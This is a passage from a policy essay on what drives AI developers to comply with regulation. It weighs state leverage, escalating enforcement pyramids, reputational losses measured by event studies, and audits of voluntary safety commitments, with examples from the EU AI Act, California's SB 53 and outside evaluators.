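Discretion also gives companies a reason to build ties with the officials who exercise it. According to Zhang, Chinese technology companies have shared ownership with political elites, hired former officials and played rival agencies off against one another. A company with good connections may face a much weaker threat than its dependence on the state suggests. Companies facing fines similarly spend on lawyers and lobbyists, but a court at least has to explain in public why a defendant won. But connections are unreliable protection. The companies caught in the 2020 crackdown had invested heavily in them, and political allies can lose their positions.

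A state may also need the company too much to carry out its threat. A suspension deprives the state of a service, tax revenue and perhaps a lead over a foreign rival. Zhang applies this reasoning to AI in a 2024 paper. The Chinese government makes policy for the industry, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. Competition with the United States and a weak economy have made it even less willing to enforce rules strictly. Zhang concludes that the AI rules offer the public "little protective value" and mainly signal support for growth, and warns that this leniency could lead to accidents. By 2026 a state fund also held a small voting stake in DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, according to Sinica.

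The most capable developers are both the most dangerous and the hardest for a state to sacrifice, which is a serious problem for the leverage explanation. Officials can still make smaller threats that would not ruin a national champion, such as delaying one product, removing one app for a week or stopping one executive from travelling. They can also make an example of a less valuable company. A voting stake in the developer may give them more leverage, but it also means the state profits when the developer launches early.

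### Dependence and attention as predictors

If discretionary leverage explains compliance, companies should comply more when they depend more on the state and when officials pay them more attention. The maximum fine should matter little. A government contractor should therefore comply more than a developer with only private customers, even if both face the same expected penalty.

If discretionary power produces compliance, companies should also change course when officials' wishes change, even if the law does not. Meta's content moderation offers suggestive evidence of this. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the Biden administration's pressure during the pandemic had been wrong. In January 2025 he announced an end to fact-checking in the United States, which matched the new government's demands. Zuckerberg presented the decision as a return to the company's roots, and an outsider cannot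 rule out that explanation.

The theory would be weakened if a company that depends heavily on the state openly ignored a clear official demand and kept its permits. It would also be weakened if, after a legislature raised the maximum fine, compliance rose among companies that need nothing from the state and attract no particular attention from officials. The theory also implies that a developer will spend the most on complying with the rules officials are currently asking about, even if its worst risks lie elsewhere.

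## The case for escalating enforcement

A regulator can start with persuasion and move to fines, and then to the threat of closure, only when a company resists. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) gave this strategy its best-known form in *Responsive Regulation*. They call the strategy responsive because each step depends on how the company reacted to the one before.

The strategy assumes that companies have mixed motives. Braithwaite, a criminologist, interviewed managers in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies and watched how they dealt with inspectors. Some cared only about profit, but many also wanted to obey the law or look after patients, and the same person could act on different motives on different days. Profit-seekers exploit a regulator that only persuades, but relying mostly on punishment insults managers who would have complied anyway and leads companies to teach one another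 how to resist in court.

Ayres and Braithwaite cite a rough estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked in the American price-control office during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible.

### The enforcement pyramid

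Ayres and Braithwaite draw the regulator's options as an enforcement pyramid. Their example, which might suit workplace safety or nursing homes, has six levels. At the base, an inspector tries to persuade the company to fix the problem. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then brings criminal charges. After that, it can temporarily shut the company down or suspend its licence, and finally revoke the licence permanently. The width of each level represents its share of enforcement activity, so most cases should end at the base. If the company starts complying, the agency returns to milder treatment.

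The most severe sanction matters mainly for its effect on companies that never face it. Without escalation, a company can gain by stalling, because it postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions while it negotiates. If each refusal brings a harsher response, stalling leaves the company worse off, and it has reason to take the inspector's first request seriously. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore expect regulators with the most severe powers to use them least. The most severe sanction is also a way to deal with companies that fines do not deter. Some inspectors told Braithwaite of nursing home owners who resented the government so much that they let it close their homes.

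A severe sanction is not enough by itself. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air cannot use that power against a minor offence, and the station knows this. Intermediate sanctions give the agency a response that the public will accept for each degree of resistance.

The book adds a second pyramid, for whole industries. It starts with self-regulation and ends with detailed government rules that carry automatic punishment. The next level above self-regulation is "enforced self-regulation", in which companies write their own rules and the state approves them and punishes violations if the companies don't. California's SB 53 comes close to this, except that no official approves a developer's framework. On this theory, developers have a reason to make SB 53 succeed, because its failure could bring a stricter law.

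### The repeated game

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, showed that escalation can make cooperation worthwhile even for a company that cares only about money. His example draws on two air pollution cases in California. In one, the agency let a firm change its production process instead of installing the legally required scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases. In the other, the agency and the firm fought for years before the firm installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed. Scholz estimated the yearly results of both cases and added hypothetical figures for the two combinations in which only one side cooperates.

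| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| **Company complies** | Company pays $2 million; emissions fall by 100 tons | Company pays $4 million; emissions fall by 125 tons |
| **Company evades** | Company pays $1 million; emissions fall by 50 tons | Company pays $3 million; emissions fall by 75 tons |

If the two sides meet only once, the company saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does, and the agency removes 25 more tons by enforcing strictly, whatever the company does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which the company faces costs of $3 million and the agency removes 75 tons, although both would prefer $2 million and 100 tons.

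Repetition changes the result if the agency plays "tit for tat", which means that it starts out flexible and then treats the company as the company behaved in the previous round. Let w be the weight that the company gives to the next round's costs compared with this round's. It combines the ordinary discount on future money with the probability that there will be another round. The total costs, in millions of dollars, are then

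**always comply: 2/(1 − w)**
**always evade: 1 + 3w/(1 − w)**

Complying is cheaper when w is above 0.5. Scholz also checks mixed strategies, such as cheating every other round, and arrives at a general condition for cooperation:

**w > the larger of (t − r)/(r − s) and (p − s)/(t − p)**

The letters stand for the company's payoffs, which are negative because they are costs. Evading a flexible agency gives t (−1), mutual cooperation gives r (−2), evading a strict agency gives p (−3), and complying under a strict agency gives s (−4). With these values, both fractions equal 0.5.

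Scholz puts the cost of capital for an average industrial company at up to 20 percent, which makes w about 0.8 if another round is certain. Complying then costs $10 million in total and evading $13 million. But if the company sees only an even chance of another round, w falls to about 0.4. Complying then costs about $3.3 million and evading $3 million, so the company cheats.

Harsher sanctions make cooperation easier to sustain. If strict enforcement cost the company $1 million more whether or not it complied, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to about 0.33, so the company with a w of 0.4 would comply.

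The example also shows that obeying a rule does not always achieve the most safety. The firm that installed the scrubber did what the law required, yet its emissions fell by less than those of the firm that the agency excused from installing one. Supporters of escalation therefore hope for more than obedience. But flexibility helps only if the agency can tell whether the company's alternative works. In the table's lower-left cell, the company has misled the agency about its emissions. An AI regulator that accepted a developer's substitute for a required test would also risk being misled.

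### The EU AI Act as a pyramid

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models as a graduated sequence. These powers match the pyramid only roughly.

| Provision | What the AI Office or the Commission can do | Nearest level of the pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue (Articles 92 and 93) | Discuss tests, safeguards and risks with the provider | Persuasion |
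| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | None; this is fact-finding |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, with outside experts and access to source code if needed | None; this is fact-finding |
| Article 93(3) | Make a provider's commitments binding and close the case | A negotiated settlement |
| Article 93 | Require compliance or risk mitigation and, at the extreme, restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | From a corrective order up to a shutdown |
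| Article 101 | Impose a fine | Civil fine |

The AI Office can skip the mildest step, a structured dialogue, because the Act says only that it "may" open one. If the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, issues an alert about systemic risk, the Office can also evaluate a model without first finding the provider's documents inadequate. Binding commitments are available only for systemic risks, so a provider accused of poor documentation cannot use them to end its case.

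The powers include no warning letter, although an information request may serve the same purpose by showing a provider that officials are paying attention. Fines can come at any stage, because Article 101 allows them for anything from an unanswered information request to an ignored order. A provider could therefore be fined long before officials consider withdrawal, or be told to withdraw its model before any fine. The powers also don't include criminal prosecution, and providers have no licence that could be revoked.

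The Commission's guidelines add something like tit for tat. According to Christoph, companies that sign the voluntary code of practice will get more trust, and those that don't, most prominently Meta, will get more information requests. But in Scholz's game, the agency rewards what a company did in the last round, and signing is only a promise to act. To match the game, the AI Office would also have to get tougher with signatories that break the code.

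### Evidence from Australia

Braithwaite and a colleague classified 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced their rules. One group had enormous powers, such as the authority to take over banks or stop production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them or prosecuted anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite call them "benign big guns". The pattern fits the theory, but as Braithwaite concedes in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, the data cannot show how effective the regulators were. An agency may also leave its powers unused because the industry has captured it.

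The best-studied example is the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which set out to follow the pyramid. In *The "Compliance" Trap*, Parker (2006) examined four of the ACCC's cases against cartels, groups of companies that fix prices or divide up markets, and interviewed ACCC staff, business people and their lawyers. The fines were small compared with the gains. In one case, estimated cartel profits were more than twice the total penalties, and in another they were more than 50 times as large.

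The ACCC made up for weak fines with long investigations, bad publicity and a message that cartels were morally wrong. This worked on the freight company TNT, which settled in one afternoon for A$6 million after the regulator opened with a demand for A$23 million. According to an account from inside the company, press coverage, legal costs and the distraction of managers justified settling, whatever a court might have imposed. TNT still publicly denied any guilt, so the pressure produced a settlement without persuading the company that it had done wrong.

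Parker's compliance trap arises when a regulator relies on moral condemnation but lacks political support for it. Companies that do not think their conduct is wrong see the condemnation as unfair, which makes them less willing to comply in the long run, and large ones lobby to weaken the regulator. If the regulator is lenient to avoid this conflict, it achieves little. Both approaches leave the regulator weak, and only politicians can change that.

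Parker chose cases that people on all sides considered successes, so the problem may be worse elsewhere. But four cases cannot show how common the trap is, and the link from resentment to later violations rests on other research. Her interviews also suggest that moral pressure can work, since many interviewees said that managers' attitudes to competition law had changed greatly over 20 years. An AI regulator might win similar acceptance for rules against helping to build weapons, but developers could well resent being publicly shamed for reporting a harmless incident late.

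Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, tested the theory more directly. They used a 2004 and 2005 survey of 999 large Australian businesses to measure how firms perceived the regulator's reactions during investigations. They found little sign that the regulator played tit for tat. Where it did, they found a little evidence of better behaviour but none of better attitudes. A more conciliatory style, based on restorative justice, was associated with better attitudes but not with better behaviour.

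These results are a problem for Ayres and Braithwaite, who expect one strategy to improve both. But the test was weak, because firms rarely encountered the strategy. The more important finding for AI may be that even a regulator committed to the pyramid seldom appeared to follow it.

Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, drew on the same survey and found stronger support. Firms that saw the ACCC as both strong and fair had better attitudes and managed compliance better. Seeing it as a threat had some influence on how firms managed compliance, but seeing it as both strong and fair had more. Only a minority of firms held this second view, however, and the firms' own resources and management styles probably mattered more. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since a firm that follows the rules has less reason to think the regulator unfair. Compliance management means things like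 training and internal procedures, which do not necessarily prevent a cartel.

### Staff, speed and credibility

Moving up the enforcement pyramid requires staff. Christoph reports that the AI Office unit for systemic-risk models is small, and that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Ayres and Braithwaite argue, however, that persuasion is cheap and that regulators save staff by settling most cases at the base of the pyramid. A regulator can also get companies to pay for investigations of themselves, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission did when it persuaded Gulf Oil to fund an independent report on the company's misconduct.

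One well-chosen victory can also help a small staff do more. After the ACCC won record penalties in two early cartel cases, most later cases settled. Those wins may have encouraged the settlements, although Australia had also raised its maximum penalties in 1993. But the enforcement pyramid gives regulators no way to find violations. In *Really responsive regulation*, Baldwin and Black (2008) ask what such theories offer a regulator whose inflexible use of staff limits its inspections. Officials cannot respond to a skipped test if they do not know that the developer skipped it.

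Speed is a harder problem for escalating enforcement. Ayres and Braithwaite think fast-changing industries need more persuasion, because detailed rules quickly go out of date. That addresses outdated rules, but tit for tat still lets a company cheat once before the agency reacts. The agency can tolerate that when the result is 50 tons of extra emissions, but not when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, which nobody can recall once others have copied them.

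A regulator can reduce this risk by starting strict and relaxing later. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators who started strict with new energy efficiency requirements and became more flexible once they knew how firms behaved and what those firms planned to do. The AI Office could skip dialogue for the gravest risks and keep the gradual approach for paperwork. It would lose some goodwill, but that seems reasonable where a single failure could be catastrophic.

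The top sanction may also be too harmful to use. Withdrawing a popular model from the European market would disrupt many businesses that had broken no rule, so a developer may conclude that the Commission would never do it. The Commission can partly address this by restricting a model's availability or imposing a fine instead. Regulators also bluff. Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of British water pollution inspectors who got results by dwelling on the humiliation of a court appearance, because the fines were tiny. They doubt that such a bluff would last long in a more litigious country, and large AI developers can afford good lawyers to challenge one.

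Cooperation grows where the same officials deal repeatedly with a few companies, but so does the risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Frontier AI has very few companies, so this risk applies to it. To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to sue. The Scientific Panel's alerts give outside experts a much smaller role.

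### Where cooperation should be highest

If the escalation theory is right, companies should cooperate most where a regulator has both a mild first step and a credible last resort. Willing companies become defensive when there is no mild first step, and unwilling companies take advantage of the regulator's patience when there is no credible last resort.

Neither rival explanation predicts that a mild first step will improve compliance. If expected penalties drive compliance, a warning before the first fine should weaken deterrence, because the first violation goes unpunished. If dependence on the state drives compliance, starting with a warning should make little difference to a company that needs a permit. The most useful comparison is therefore between regulators that can impose equally severe sanctions but differ in how harshly they begin.

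On paper, the EU and China both have a mild first step and a severe last one, while California has nothing more severe than capped fines. If developers believe that the EU and China would use their strongest powers, this difference should make them cooperate more with European and Chinese officials than with Californian ones. Cooperation here means doing more than the rules require, such as voluntarily telling officials about a dangerous capability.

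## The case that reputation and companies' own commitments matter most

A company can lose more from a scandal than from the accompanying fine. Customers can leave, investors can demand a higher return and engineers can take jobs elsewhere, all without having to prove a violation. Some observers therefore think these groups and professional norms constrain companies more than the state does.

If reputation and companies' own commitments matter most, we should expect a developer to be most careful where outsiders can see what it does and where an accident would hurt people it does business with. We should also expect it to keep some promises that no law requires. The maximum fine and the developer's dependence on officials should both be poor predictors of its conduct.

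### Obeying a rule because it seems legitimate

*Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, makes the best-known case against explaining obedience by fear of punishment. Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents about everyday offences such as speeding, littering and shoplifting, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts had a right to their obedience reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler allowed for how likely they thought punishment was. Respondents' own sense of right and wrong mattered even more. Their view of the authorities depended largely on whether officials had treated them fairly, for example by listening to them, and less on whether the outcome had favoured them.

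Employees have consciences, so an engineer who accepts that a safety test is reasonable will run it properly even when nobody would notice a shortcut. A fine has almost no deterrent effect when the chance of detection is close to zero.

Tyler's argument applies only partly to AI companies, however. A driver decides alone whether to speed, whereas the executive who sets a model's release date may never meet the engineers who test it. A rival's launch can also lead both to set aside their scruples. Companies can pay lobbyists to change a rule they dislike. And AI developers have no professional body that can bar them from practising, as doctors do, so an engineer who cuts corners risks losing a job but not the right to work in the field.

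Parker and Nielsen found that Australian firms managed compliance better if they saw the regulator as strong and fair, which gives Tyler's argument limited support. But legitimacy probably affects how carefully a company follows a rule that costs little to follow more than whether it accepts one that would delay a major product.

### How an event study isolates a reputational loss

Economists estimate reputational losses with event studies, which measure how a company's share price reacts when investors first learn of misconduct. The researcher first uses earlier trading, often about a year of it, to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. The unexplained part of the movement on the day of the news is then

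**abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. The researcher adds up the abnormal returns over a few days, converts the total into money, and subtracts the fine and any compensation. The remainder is the reputational loss, meaning investors' estimate of the future business the company will lose.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, with α at zero and β at 1.2. A regulator announces a $200 million fine and $300 million in compensation on a day when the market rises 0.5 percent. The company's shares should rise 0.6 percent, but they fall 2.4 percent, so the abnormal return is −3 percent, or −$3 billion. Subtracting the $500 million in payments leaves a reputational loss of $2.5 billion.

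That remainder includes anything else investors inferred from the news, such as possible lawsuits, stricter regulation or the end of a profitable practice. If an AI accident led investors to expect a harsh new law, a simple event study would count the law's expected cost as lost reputation, even though the state would impose that cost.

British financial regulators once suited this method unusually well because they normally announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) collected 341 enforcement announcements from 2001 to early 2011, of which 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then dropped cases in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unclear, the company had changed owners or other news might have moved the share price.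 This left 40 cases.

Over the three days around the announcement, the shares fell an average of 1.68 percent more than market movements would predict. Fines averaged 0.15 percent of the company's value and compensation 0.12 percent, leaving a reputational loss of 1.41 percent. That is about nine times the fine, as the paper's abstract reports, but only about five times the fine and compensation together. Companies that paid more did not suffer larger reputational losses, so investors seem to have reacted to the misconduct rather than the size of the penalty.

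### Why it matters who was harmed

In the British cases, the average reputational loss depended on whom the company had harmed. It was 2.31 percent in the 26 of 40 cases where the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for instance by selling them unsuitable products. In the other 14, where the company had harmed outsiders, for instance through weak controls on money laundering, Armour and colleagues found no reputational loss. They also found that the 2.31 percent loss was no larger when the misconduct was clearly profitable, which counts against the explanation that it was simply profit the companies would lose by ending the misconduct.

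American accounting fraud fits the same pattern, because its main victims are investors. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 companies that federal authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost an average of 38 percent of their market value when the news came out. The paper attributes about a quarter of that loss to the share price falling to the level accurate accounts would have supported, 9 percent to expected legal penalties and two thirds to reputation. The reputational loss was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, which averaged only $23.5 million per company. Reputational losses were also larger for companies that relied more on promises their business partners could not easily enforce in court.

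The results for pollution are different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties cost them, leaving no significant loss to attribute to reputation. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, the sample contained 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and the fines were known for 148. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, extended it to more recent cases, and again found no significant reputational penalty.

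The usual explanation is that trading partners can change their terms. A cheated customer buys elsewhere or demands a discount, and a deceived investor wants a higher return. A family downstream of a polluting steel mill has no terms to change because it buys nothing from the mill, and the mill's customers still get the same steel. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders. That is a substantial concession to the penalty explanation, because it means reputation is weakest where the victims have no other protection.

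Whether a failure would hurt customers or only outsiders makes a large difference for the illustrative developer that could save $50 million by skipping a safety test. Suppose investors value the developer at $200 billion. If the failure would hurt customers and cost the developer the 2.31 percent of its value seen in Britain, the loss is about $4.6 billion. Skipping the test then stops being worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeds about 1.1 percent. That loss may be an overestimate, since Armour and colleagues found some evidence that larger companies lose a smaller share of their value. If the failure would hurt only outsiders and the reputational loss is zero, a $1 million fine leaves the developer $49 million better off even if exposure is certain.

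Both financial studies also cover only companies that a public authority pursued. Most of the loss came from the market, but officials established much of what had happened, and reputational losses still depend on someone detecting the misconduct and publishing it.

### Which kind of victim an AI accident would have

Some AI accidents hurt paying customers, who can move to a rival developer within days. For example, a coding agent may delete a company's database, or a chatbot may leak the company's documents. Reputation should give developers a strong reason to prevent these accidents, particularly because customers cannot inspect a model thoroughly and have to trust its developer.

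The worst AI accidents would mostly hurt people who don't use the model involved. An epidemic that someone started with a model's help, for example, could kill people who had never used it. California's definition of catastrophic risk mainly describes harm of this kind. Less deadly harms can also fall on non-users, as in the scandal over the chatbot Grok, whose users made sexualised images of other people from photographs of them.

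Employees complicate this division, because they are trading partners who may care about outsiders. A researcher who thinks an employer is endangering the public can join a competitor, so a developer that harms third parties can lose skilled staff. This works only if the researcher learns of the danger and others hear about it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

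Customers might also abandon a developer after a catastrophe that did not harm them, and studies of ordinary pollution do not rule this out. But the threat of losing customers has the same weakness that Shavell found in liability, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. For reputation to prevent a catastrophe, customers would have to punish companies for near misses, but the American state laws keep most incident reports confidential.

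### Audits of voluntary promises

AI developers have made many safety promises without a legal duty to, and researchers have checked whether they kept some of them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight commitments from 15 companies, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities and protect model weights. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed on about 76 percent and settled the rest with their co-authors.

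Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may have strengthened members' norms, but they were also among the largest developers, with more staff to write reports and more reason to sign up.

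The results for individual promises fit the reputation explanation fairly well. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which is advertising as well as safety information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government. The average score for protecting model weights, where a failure could endanger people outside the company, was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent fits its scores for individual companies.) Low scores do not prove weak security, because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences.

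At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 that had appeared and listed six signatories that had published none, including France's Mistral. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria, which they took largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

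Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard, so a low score partly reflects how young the field is. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. In many frameworks, the company wrote only that it "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to show that it broke its word.

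These scores measure what companies wrote. xAI promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers normally report them. It also removed its draft framework's specific capability thresholds from the final version.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its July 2026 index, it gathered public evidence and survey answers up to 3 June on nine companies, covering 37 indicators. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

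| Company | White House indicators met, end of 2024 | Framework score, 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Fourth place |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
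| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No framework | F |

OpenAI and Anthropic lead every column, which suggests lasting differences between companies. Lower down, the ranking depends on the method. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind on its written framework but ranks lower in the index. A customer who wanted to punish the less careful of the two would not know which to avoid.

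Low grades also don't seem to put much pressure on the companies that receive them. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index*, xAI and DeepSeek both received a D. Seven months later, both received an F. The top three scores also fell, each by less than a tenth of a point.

### Safety policies before and after they became compulsory

California began to require published frameworks in January 2026, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers that August. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. This suggests that reputation alone had not been enough. Some of the new versions still lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

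But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped their most demanding commitments, which were to pause development if a model came close to a specified danger threshold. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors did.

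The retreat is serious evidence that reputation alone is not enough to hold companies to their commitments. The companies weakened pledges they had made publicly, and outside experts noticed. Anthropic still came first in the index, with almost the same score as in December. A ranking puts little pressure on the leader if its closest rivals weaken their promises too.

SB 53 may have contributed to the retreat, because it allows fines when a developer breaks its own framework, and a developer that promises less risks fewer fines. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, and Stelling and colleagues judged it less comprehensive than the company's older voluntary policy. Competition is probably the larger cause, since a pause could cost a developer far more than a $1 million fine. But the risk of fines gives lawyers another reason to replace "will" with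 "may" in a company's commitments.

A proper test would grade the same companies' policies on the same criteria before and after the laws took effect. Stelling and colleagues' scores could serve as the earlier grades. Meanwhile, outsiders can compare a company's framework with its conduct, as the watchdog group the Midas Project did in a complaint about OpenAI.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

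In late 2026, two leading developers made a commitment that none of the American state laws yet required. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own staff's. It compared these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

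OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. A delay could matter a great deal if a report criticised a model that OpenAI was about to release.

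Both companies had given outsiders access before, though usually for a narrower purpose. OpenAI has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR stated that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the report.

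METR also reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risk from automated AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with the updated review. Outside review can therefore influence what a company publishes, but this does not show that it makes a model safer.

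The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish its findings. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on the companies for access. An assessor that fears losing access may soften its criticism even if nobody asks it to.

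Publicity is one plausible motive. OpenAI's announcement came about a month after Anthropic's, as one would expect if they were competing for the same business customers' trust. The right to publish also makes the promise more believable, because a company that expected terrible findings would be less likely to grant that right.

Expected regulation is another reason to work with assessors. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and a developer that already works with assessors can influence what lawmakers and auditors regard as normal. The federal government had also begun to intervene in releases. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 OpenAI limited its first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Independent findings could help a developer answer officials' questions the next time they intervene.

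Some managers may believe that outside scrutiny makes their models safer. The retreat from pause pledges does not disprove this, but it suggests that managers don't act on such beliefs when keeping a promise threatens their company's competitive position. Admitting six assessors is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development. The motives will be easier to tell apart after the first damaging report, when a company that wanted good publicity would be tempted to narrow the assessors' access, while one that believed in the scheme would maintain their access and fix the problem.

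### Promises made in the shadow of the state

A sceptic can reply that these promises were never really voluntary. The White House requested the 2023 commitments and promised "decisive action to keep Americans safe" when it announced them. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Signing may have been an easy way to delay or shape those regulations. On this view, companies make voluntary commitments in response to informal pressure, and the success of those commitments is evidence for state power.

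The change of administration in January 2025 could have tested this. The new government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which removed much of the federal threat behind the companies' commitments, but it left the commitments themselves in place. However, Wang and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence three weeks before the change. Later events fit the sceptic's account quite well. Frameworks became fuller where California and the EU had made them compulsory, while the pause pledges, which California's law did not require, grew weaker.

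Evidence from China supports the same conclusion. The index's reviewers noted that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no published safety framework, and attributed the two companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own leadership. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had promised a framework at the Seoul summit. In Europe, Mistral broke the same promise, although the European Commission could not yet fine anyone when the institute collected its evidence.

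The sceptic can also attribute almost any good deed by a company to a wish to avoid some future law. If every such deed counts as fear of the state, no evidence could support reputation or conviction as the motive. A fairer test is whether companies keep burdensome promises when the threat of regulation recedes. If Congress overrode the state AI laws and Anthropic and OpenAI still let their assessors publish embarrassing findings, fear of regulation would be a poor explanation.

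## Whether the size of a fine or the chance of being caught changes conduct

If companies respond to expected penalties, violations should fall when a state raises its fines or catches more offenders. The laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether this happens. Some of the best evidence comes from pollution control, because American regulators have fined polluters for decades and large plants must report every month how much they discharge. Researchers can therefore compare discharges before and after a penalty, both at the fined plant and at nearby plants.

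### One fine and the neighbouring mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills. Each mill's permit limited the solids in its waste water and the oxygen the waste would use up as it decomposed in a river. Shimshack and Ward used about 33,000 monthly readings from 1990 to 1996 to estimate how a mill's chance of exceeding a limit changed after the regulator fined any mill in the same jurisdiction, usually a state.

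Fines were rare and small. The mills recorded 423 violations between 1988 and 1996, and regulators imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000. If each fine punished one violation, a mill that broke its limit had about a 6 percent chance of being fined and an expected penalty of about $2,700.

Yet one additional fine cut the violation rate across the state by about two thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that was fined. Their operators apparently concluded that the regulator was readier to punish than they had thought, as the theory of general deterrence predicts. Studies that follow only the punished plant would miss most of this effect. The statewide reduction shrank to about 27 percent in the second year, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect.

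The number of violations prevented was small, because the mills usually complied anyway. In an average month, just over 2 percent of them were in violation. In a state with ten mills, a two-thirds reduction would mean about one violation a year instead of two or three.

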